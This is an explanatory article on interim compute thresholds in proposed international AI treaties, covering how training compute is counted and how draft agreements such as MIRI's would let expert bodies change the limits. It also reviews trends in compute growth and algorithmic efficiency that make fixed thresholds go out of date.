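# Interim compute thresholds set by a treaty's technical body

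## What an interim compute threshold is and who could issue one

An interim compute threshold is a provisional limit, set under an international treaty on artificial intelligence, on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model before a legal duty or prohibition applies. An expert body under the treaty would issue the threshold, which would bind the treaty's member states, known as the parties, until they or a council acting for them agreed on their own. No treaty with a compute threshold is in force. Supporters of giving an expert body this power point out that training methods and hardware change within months, while governments can take years to negotiate and ratify an amendment. Critics point out that states would have to obey a number none of them had voted for.

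### Counting training compute

An AI model contains parameters, internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training consists of running data through the model and adjusting the parameters, over and over, so that the outputs improve. All of this is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training a model is its training compute. (The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. A compute threshold refers to the total.)

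For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

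An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this method alongside the parameter-based one. The method multiplies the number of chips by the speed they actually reach and by the time they run. Sixteen thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 69 days to reach the Llama total. If a developer's two estimates differ greatly, something in the declaration is probably wrong.

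Neither method settles which computation to count. Developers now train models further after the main run, and they often use one model to write training data for another. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters of the released model, with exclusions only under clear criteria. An expert body that controls the counting rule can change which models a threshold covers without changing the number. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10^24 to generate its training data. The model exceeds the threshold only if the rule counts the data generation.

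### Why a treaty might contain such a number

The European Union already uses a compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much compute.

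Compute appeals to regulators partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Outsiders such as data centre owners can help check the figure without seeing trade secrets. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities. Erben and colleagues list these advantages and judge compute the best proxy now available for a model's capabilities before release.

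They also acknowledge its weaknesses. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Some recent models gain much of their capability from extra computation while answering a question, which a training total does not include. As a result, the compute used in the main training run has become less correlated with capability, so any fixed threshold needs regular review.

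Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch every model above some level of danger, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues prefer to use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, which means it has to rise as the leading developers spend more. If a treaty gave experts power over the threshold without stating its purpose, they would have to choose between these two aims, which is more a political choice than a technical one.

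Drafters can make the threshold easier to change by putting it in an annex. A treaty's articles contain its lasting obligations, and changing them usually requires states to ratify an amendment, often through their parliaments. The treaty can allow a simpler procedure for amending an annex, such as a vote at the conference of the parties (the meeting of all member states). But using an annex does not by itself give any other body the power to change the threshold. If only the conference can amend the annex and it meets once a year, the threshold can still be wrong for most of that year.

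### Scientists, secretariats and councils

Proposals for AI institutions often refer to "an expert body" or "a board" without specifying who sits on it. Either term can mean independent scientists, an international secretariat or a governing council of states, and a compute threshold would carry a different kind of authority depending on which of them issued it.

Independent scientists serve as individuals and take no instructions from a government. The United Nations has such a group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose role is to inform governments. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes a brief that the panel released in November on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, argued for two separate scientific processes. One would be a broad UN process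 with reports over several years. The other would be a narrower annual assessment of advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists, which could work faster and in more technical depth. The UN process would have the legitimacy of universal membership. A scientific committee with power over a compute threshold would face the same tension between speed and legitimacy more sharply, because its output would temporarily be law.

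A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation, usually led by a director-general. They work full time and would receive the declarations and inspection reports used to judge whether a threshold still works. This makes a secretariat the natural candidate to issue an interim threshold when speed matters. It also depends on member states for its budget and leadership.

A governing council consists of some of the party states and acts between meetings of the full conference. Its delegates may well be engineers, but they vote as their governments instruct. The International Atomic Energy Agency has both a staff, headed by a director-general, and a Board of Governors made up of 35 states, which takes many of the political decisions. If such a council issues an interim threshold, states are still making the decision, though fewer of them. A state without a seat can object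 that it had no vote, but not that experts have displaced governments.

Scientific committees and secretariats both count as technical bodies here. A treaty can also give several organs a role in setting the threshold. For example, a scientific committee might recommend a number, the director-general might put it into force, and the council might confirm or cancel it.

### Four degrees of power

Suppose the annex sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the technical body concludes that it should be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty could give that conclusion any of four effects.

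| Power | What the technical body does | Number in force if states do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Publishes its finding | 10^25 |
| Propose | Puts the new number before the council or conference for a vote | 10^25 |
| Issue an interim value | Puts the new number into force while states consider it | 5 × 10^24, for as long as the treaty allows |
| Decide finally | Replaces the old number | 5 × 10^24, with no end date |

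The most important differences are in the right-hand column. If the technical body can only advise or propose, the old threshold stays in place while governments are slow, divided or busy with something else. Under an interim power, the new threshold applies during such delays, and a state that dislikes it has to gather votes against it rather than simply wait. The body's decision is not final, because states can reverse it and, if the treaty has an expiry clause, the threshold lapses on a set date unless they confirm it.

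### The settings of an interim power

"Interim" describes a wide range of powers, some of them very weak. At least one draft agreement gives its technical body a thirty-day interim power. The practical effect of such a clause depends on a few of its terms, and changing one can undo the effect of another.

A trigger determines when the body may act. It could be a date, a request from a party, or a finding, for instance that a model trained below the threshold has shown dangerous capabilities in a test. A strict trigger reserves the power for emergencies, but parties may dispute whether one has occurred, so the treaty needs someone who can settle such disputes quickly.

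The treaty must also specify whether experts may lower the threshold, raise it, or both. Lowering it tightens the rule because more training runs fall under it, and raising it loosens the rule. There is a fair argument for letting experts only tighten. Developers would lose time and money from a mistaken tightening until states corrected it, but a mistaken loosening may allow someone to train a dangerous model in the meantime, and copies of that model will survive any correction. However, a threshold that experts can only lower will cover more and more ordinary projects as computation gets cheaper. It also can't be raised to keep pace with the top 10 or 20 models, if that is the aim.

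A cap on the size of each change does not limit the total change if the body can act repeatedly. If it may halve the threshold each time, three uses lower it from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of what the parties agreed. To limit the total change, a drafter has to measure the cap from the last number that states themselves approved, or limit how often the body can act.

The power an interim threshold gives the expert body depends on both its duration and the council's voting rules. In a council of 20 states that decides by two-thirds, a decision takes 14 votes. If the interim value stands unless the council overturns it, seven states can keep it in force by withholding their votes. If it lapses unless the council confirms it, seven states can end it the same way. The default therefore decides the outcome whenever neither side has 14 votes. A short duration with a duty to confirm gives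 the experts little more than a temporary emergency power. A long duration with a two-thirds vote to overturn makes the interim value close to a final decision.

The last setting is the number that applies once the interim value ends. Returning to the old number preserves the states' original bargain. But if the experts acted because that number had become unsafe, a deadlocked council would let it return on a known date, and a developer could schedule a large training run for just after that date. The treaty could instead keep the interim value until states agree on a replacement, which avoids this problem but makes a temporary power permanent whenever the states fail to agree. A compromise would let the body renew its number once, with fresh reasons.

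Because training takes time, the threshold may change during a run. A developer might start a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, lawful under a threshold of 10^25, and learn on day 40 that the threshold is now 5 × 10^24. The treaty has to provide for that case, either by exempting runs already under way or by requiring the developer to stop or seek permission. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU's rules have developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a run, before training begins. A treaty could also settle at that point which threshold governs the run.

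### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

By December 2026, governments had not reached these questions and were still discussing whether to negotiate at all. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. His proposals, as allAfrica reports them, include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, but no limit on training compute. He urged states to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

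Two weeks earlier, nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a declaration in Paris. Neither the United States nor China signed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. It contains no compute threshold and leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

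The European Union is renewing its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). EU officials have so far failed to win over President Trump, but they hope that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has weakened him. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects the effort to take time.

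Canada has the most specific institution in mind. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke in favour of an international body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the idea of a Technology Stability Board to the other G7 countries. Carney also raised AI with President Xi Jinping in November. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), Canada's account of that meeting includes a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or date. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon was still pressing for a quick start on 3 December.

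The board's powers remain vague. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) describes it as a board "to regulate AI", which suggests binding powers. In The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Solomon names a narrower function, evaluating models before their release. Carney's chosen model, the Financial Stability Board, also suggests a weak body. It works by recommendation, and its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, so it resembles a council of state officials more than a panel of scientists. In its draft guidance on AI, the Financial Stability Board (2026) "strongly encouraged" the managers of financial firms to refer to its practices.

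A Technology Stability Board on that pattern could advise on a compute threshold and perhaps propose one, but under these descriptions it would have no power to issue an interim value. Evaluation before release is also too late for this purpose, because a compute threshold is supposed to catch a training run at the start, and by then the developer has finished it.

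## What draft AI treaties say about changing the number

Researchers and campaign groups have written draft treaties that include compute thresholds, while governments are still discussing whether to negotiate. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and wrote the draft for governments to use if that changes.

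### MIRI's thresholds and the bodies that control them

The agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". This limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly if those could be predicted before training.

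Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal under supervision. The state concerned must report the code, data and estimated compute beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Developers need no permission below 10^22 FLOP, which is about a week of computation on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of finished models.

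The agreement is run by an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, a secretariat under a Director-General. The Council at first has only two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the Technical Body. More states could join the Council, but under the present wording each new member would also have a veto. The thresholds also bind all the other parties, which have no vote.

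Normally the Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions. But when "inaction poses a security risk", Article III allows the Director-General to immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that states must place under monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted AI research. Such a change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either Council member can refuse.

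Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models trained under its supervision and use the results to help judge whether the thresholds still work. Scher and colleagues expect some algorithmic progress despite the agreement's restrictions on research, and these tests are one way to detect it.

### An emergency order, from day 0 to day 31

Suppose tests show that a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP has alarming abilities, and on day 0 the Director-General lowers the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23. Every party must now prohibit training runs between those two figures, including runs that inspectors could have approved the day before.

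If the United States and China both agree with the order, the limit is 3 × 10^23 on day 10. Because they approve the order before the thirty days are up, the limit is still 3 × 10^23 on day 31 and no longer has an end date.

Suppose one government approves and the other withholds its approval. The limit on day 10 is again 3 × 10^23. By day 31 the order has lapsed, because the Council acts only by consensus, and the limit is back at 10^24. This can happen even if the second government never objected and only spent the month studying the test results.

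The effect is less clear if one government vetoes the order early, for example on day 5. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, which suggests that the order ends that day and the limit on day 10 is 10^24. But the emergency clause provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for what happens afterwards. A lawyer could argue that this specific rule overrides the general one, in which case the limit on day 10 is still 3 × 10^23.

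| What the Council members do | Limit on day 10 | Limit on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| One approves, the other withholds approval | 3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| One vetoes on day 5, and the veto works at once | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| One vetoes on day 5, but the thirty days are guaranteed | 3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

The commentary supports reading the veto as immediate. Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which also fits a veto that can cut them short. On that reading, the clause prevents delay in lowering the threshold but doesn't stop the United States or China from vetoing the change.

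The return to 10^24 on day 31 would also have a limited effect, because runs above 10^22 FLOP still need signatures from both countries' inspectors. A government that wanted the lower limit could tell its inspectors to refuse every run above 3 × 10^23. The Director-General's order therefore matters most for runs that both countries had already approved or would otherwise have approved.

### What Article III leaves open

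Runs already under way are the most immediate problem. A run that both inspectors approved, with a planned total of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, might have used 10^23 by day 0. It becomes illegal at once if the new limit applies to the planned total, but can continue until it reaches the limit if only the compute used so far counts. According to a table in the agreement's appendix, a cluster as fast as 100 H100 chips, working at full rated speed, needs about 117 days for 10^24 FLOP. On that cluster, the run would cross the new limit around day 23, a week before the order might lapse.

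A rule in Article IV might apply. A state that "discovers" a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The word "discovers" suggests hidden or mistaken runs rather than ones inspectors have already approved. If the rule does cover approved runs, the technical body could decide case by case which may finish. That would be workable but would give it a good deal of discretion over individual companies. Models finished before day 0 are a simpler case, because the agreement restricts training but not the use of these models.

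No provision prevents the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 30. This gap is minor if an objecting government can veto each order immediately. But if every order is guaranteed to last thirty days, the Director-General could keep the limit at 3 × 10^23 indefinitely by renewing the order over one Council member's objection. That member also could not dismiss the Director-General alone if recall requires consensus too.

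Article IV also allows the technical body to pause a "class of training runs" when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, until it considers the runs safe to continue. Pausing all runs above 3 × 10^23 FLOP would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold, but the pause would have no thirty-day limit and would not need the Council's confirmation. Either member could presumably veto it.

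The emergency clause also covers "changes" in general, so the Director-General could use it to raise the threshold as well as lower it. Scher and colleagues seem to have tightening in mind, since they describe the agreement as resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits. But a Director-General could argue that a state outside the agreement is catching up and that the limit has become a security risk. Thirty days is a long time for a raised threshold, because by the appendix's figures, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100 chips could complete 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day at full speed. A one-word change restricting the emergency power to reductions would close this gap.

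The articles conflict on changes that are not urgent. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes, which suggests that the Council must adopt them. Under Article XIV, the body may change definitions itself, "subject to the Executive Council's veto power". If Article XIV prevails and both governments stay silent, a routine change stands indefinitely, but an emergency change lapses after a month. The Director-General would then have reason to start both procedures on day 0. The drafters probably didn't intend that, and they could fix it by choosing one default for both procedures.

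### Smaller limits mean smaller clusters

A lower training limit also affects the agreement's hardware rules. States must place any cluster faster than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Smaller clusters can stay outside because they are too slow to be of much use for a prohibited run. Even at full speed, 16 H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they would reach 3 × 10^23 in about seven months. To keep the two-year margin, the Director-General would also have to lower the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five.

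Article III permits that change on the same day, but states could hardly carry it out in time. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to take about 100 days to register clusters of 100 H100 chips and until the second year to register clusters of 16. An order covering clusters of five would expire long before inspectors found those clusters.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: supervising known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. As the threshold falls, the first two remain feasible but cost more. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A Director-General can lower the legal limit quickly, but below some point it can be enforced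 only against those who declare their hardware honestly.

### A council of fifteen instead of two

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has an online companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Much of its wording matches MIRI's agreement, including the Director-General's thirty-day power and the starting limit of 10^24 FLOP. The governing council is quite different, with 15 members and no vetoes. Its members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by region.

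When an emergency change needs confirming, the Council first seeks a consensus. If it hasn't reached one after 24 hours, it votes, and a majority of the members present and voting decides. If all 15 members vote, eight votes keep the limit at 3 × 10^23 beyond day 30. The Council can also meet with only ten members, in which case six votes are enough. The change could be confirmed even if the United States and China both voted against it, and neither country could end it just by delaying its reply. But if six members stay away, the Council can't vote and the order lapses.

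Under the draft's *Article IV*, the Council can exempt a project above the threshold, for example in medicine, only by a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, whereas eight states are enough to maintain a lower limit.

A threshold change would also be much easier than a formal amendment. *Article XIV* lets the Secretariat change definitions with a Council majority, whereas every party must accept an amendment. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless even one party rejects it within 90 days, which is three times as long as an emergency order lasts.

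In theory, the experts' number is more likely to stand under the fifteen-member version, but the two countries with the most advanced AI would have to accept that they could be outvoted on it. MIRI's version instead gives each of them a veto, which Scher and colleagues justify on the grounds that no AI agreement could work without both. Neither version is finished legal drafting. In the companion to the book, its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law, which may explain some of the gaps.

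### Yearly conferences and safety institutes

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves changes to the number to the parties, at least at first. It bans AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate developers above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. The parties meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, but the draft has no voting rule for these meetings and no emergency procedure. In the example above, nobody could issue an order on day 0, and the limit would still be 10^24 FLOP on days 10 and 31 unless the parties met and agreed to change it within the month.

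Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith over a new international agency, which "would be responsible for adjusting" both thresholds and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The article requires no confirmation by states and sets no time limit. Miotti's treaty therefore initially gives experts the weakest role of any of these texts. That role could become the strongest if the parties agree to create the agency, but the negotiations may never finish.

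Changing the number would also have wider effects than in MIRI's agreement, because Miotti's ban covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them. If the agency lowered the limit to 3 × 10^23, models lawfully trained at 5 × 10^23 would become illegal to keep. An interim value would be awkward under this ban because a company can resume a paused training run on day 31 but can't easily recover a model it has had to delete.

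*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and outlines a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. It describes the institutes as "best placed to specify and revise" the threshold, and they would also decide how to count compute. The outline has no voting rule for the institutes, so it would not settle which number applied if the British institute wanted 10^24 and the American one 10^25. It also sets no end date for the number. As of early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

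A mistake in this threshold would harm developers less than a mistake in MIRI's, because crossing it leads to audits rather than a ban. The institutes could still order a pause if they judged a model's risk unacceptable, and the states would have to enforce it. Scholefield and colleagues see precedents in American legislation and executive action. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI let the Secretary of Commerce revise its 10^26 threshold, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the bill's threshold. However, the Secretary and the state agency each answer to a single government.

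### Raising the limit again

Most of these drafts focus on lowering the threshold. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how states should eventually raise it. Finke assumes a cap on training compute agreed between the NATO countries and China. Over the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

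Finke sees two likely sources of conflict in giving an expert council more authority. States and experts may weigh risks differently, with one side more worried about unemployment and the other about loss of control. They may also agree on the risks but differ in how cautious they want to be. Governments that expect such disagreements would be less willing to join, so the organisation can only make proposals. If all the parties are unlikely to agree, Finke would let a chosen subset of them decide.

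This is almost the reverse of MIRI's emergency clause, which lets one official act within hours and governments respond afterwards. One treaty could include both mechanisms, letting experts tighten the limit quickly but requiring states to agree before anyone loosens it. Finke also warns that a fixed end date, besides letting developers prepare for it, gives lobbyists a date to target. Day 30 would have the same effect on a smaller scale.

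| Draft | Who changes the number | Vote required | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, urgent change | Director-General | None at first; then consensus of the United States and China | Thirty days; no end date once approved |
| Scher and colleagues, routine change | Technical body | Consensus or absence of a veto, depending on the article | No end date |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, urgent change | Director-General | None at first; then a majority of Council members present and voting | Thirty days; no end date once approved |
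| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, routine change | Secretariat | Council majority | No end date |
| Miotti, at first | Parties, meeting at least yearly | Not specified | Until the parties change it |
| Miotti, after an agency exists | The agency | Not specified | No end date |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Not specified | No end date |
| Finke, raising the limit | Parties, on conditions an expert organisation proposes | Agreement of all parties or a chosen subset | Not specified |

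A state that objects to a new threshold can't escape a thirty-day order by leaving the treaty, because withdrawal takes twelve months' notice in MIRI's agreement and six in Miotti's. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Leaving is a practical option only when a change has no end date. In MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would have little reason to leave over such a change, since it requires at least their acquiescence. The other parties have no vote on it, and Article XV requires them to hand over or disable their larger chip clusters before they withdraw.

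## How fast a fixed number goes out of date

The draft treaties allow anything from a few hours to a year or more for changing a threshold. How fast the process needs to be depends on how poorly the old threshold works by the time governments replace it. Thresholds go out of date mainly because leading developers use more computation each year and better algorithms let them do more with the same amount. Researchers have measured the growth in computation much better than the improvement in algorithms.

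### Growth in the largest training runs

Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. More chips, faster chips and longer training runs each contributed a similar share of the growth. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months.

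If the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^T during a decision that takes T years. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a two-year delay makes the largest runs 4.5^2, or about 20, times larger. A threshold that began at a tenth of the largest run would then be at about one two-hundredth of the new largest run.

Actual models fit this arithmetic fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok-3, released 23 months later, took 4.6 × 10^26, or 22 times as much.

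Growth in training compute may slow. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier developers are likely to reach that limit around 2027. If they did not compensate with more chips, annual growth in compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Chip supply also limits growth, because the largest run can't outgrow it forever. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at that rate, a two-year delay would leave a threshold too low by a factor of about six.

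### How many models a threshold covers

Erben and colleagues also forecast how many models would exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their uncertainty ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models. An office could perhaps evaluate 25 models properly but not 2,007, so the forecast is of little help in deciding how many people to hire.

The count so far is near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thinks are below but can't rule out. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the total is certainly higher now. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, puts the count between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, so 2,007 in 2026 looks very unlikely. Some of the spread comes from the counting rule. Epoch AI counts a base model once, however many versions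 the developer builds on it, and a regulator that counted every version would get a much larger number.

Thirty-three models is more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want a threshold to cover, and they recommend raising the EU's number to 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. On the central projection, the recommended threshold would cover too many models about fifteen months after the study recommending it came out.

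### Better algorithms pull the other way

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training, a seventh of GPT-4's total. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Statistical studies of how well models predict text have found similar rates. Estimates based on test scores tend to be higher, some well over tenfold a year.

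The cost of reaching a given test score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year as Epoch AI estimated in September 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the fall as faster than for any other transformative technology. But prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so the fall in prices isn't a measure of training compute.

The same delay formula applies to efficiency, except that we divide the threshold by the result. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take a ninth of that in two years. The table starts from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and shows what a treaty would need to change it to after each delay, depending on what the threshold is for.

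| Delay | To keep pace with the largest runs (4.5-fold growth) | To cap capability (threefold efficiency gain) | To cap capability (tenfold efficiency gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 1 year | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 years | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

After two years, the thresholds needed for the two purposes differ by a factor of about 180, even at the lower efficiency rate. An expert body told only to keep the number "up to date" could justify either multiplying it by 20 or dividing it by 9.

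The efficiency columns are much less certain than the growth column. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, one technique saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. An efficiency rate measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how far a low threshold has to fall. Experiments could settle this, but Erben and colleagues consider them prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. They also warn that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which a smooth yearly rate does not show.

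They would lower a threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number also covers many older models. That makes sense for a law that asks developers to run evaluations, but less sense for a treaty like MIRI's, which bans training above its limit to prevent a capability from being developed.

### Errors in the count

Hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute can differ by up to a factor of two, though they come much closer with good information. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. But chips in large training runs typically reach only 20% to 60% of their rated speed, so an inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates of the run is left with a threefold range of compute estimates.

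Outsiders often have less information than that. Of Epoch AI's compute estimates for the 33 models on its list, it rates nine as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores, but when it tried this on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, incorrectly placing it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

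These errors are a problem for small adjustments. If a technical body cut a threshold by a third, the change would be smaller than the difference there can be between the two estimates for a single model.

A compute threshold also depends on what counts toward the total. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and Erben and colleagues take this as a sign that compute is shifting toward post-training. Post-training can also take very little compute. In one of their examples, training a 405-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original model, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They call that gain marginal, but note that such techniques can improve particular capabilities much more, and those might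 be the dangerous ones.

Synthetic data is training data that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate it out of the total, since developers can reuse the data and auditors can hardly trace where it came from. Their study was written for the EU's AI Act, but the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Working backwards from test scores is unreliable when a model relies heavily on inference, the computation it does while answering. Epoch AI does not attempt it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

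### A break in the trend in 2026

The best new evidence on how fast a fixed threshold goes out of date comes from OpenAI's own records. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main training run, and proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it used to in a year, so a body that reviewed its threshold every six months would face about three and a half years of progress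 at the old rate each time.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the jump, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump is partly a one-off. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

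Even if the break is real, a technical body couldn't tell from it alone whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Loss falls when developers use more compute and when they use it more efficiently, and these two causes can require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator would need to know how much compute went into each of the 13 models to tell them apart.

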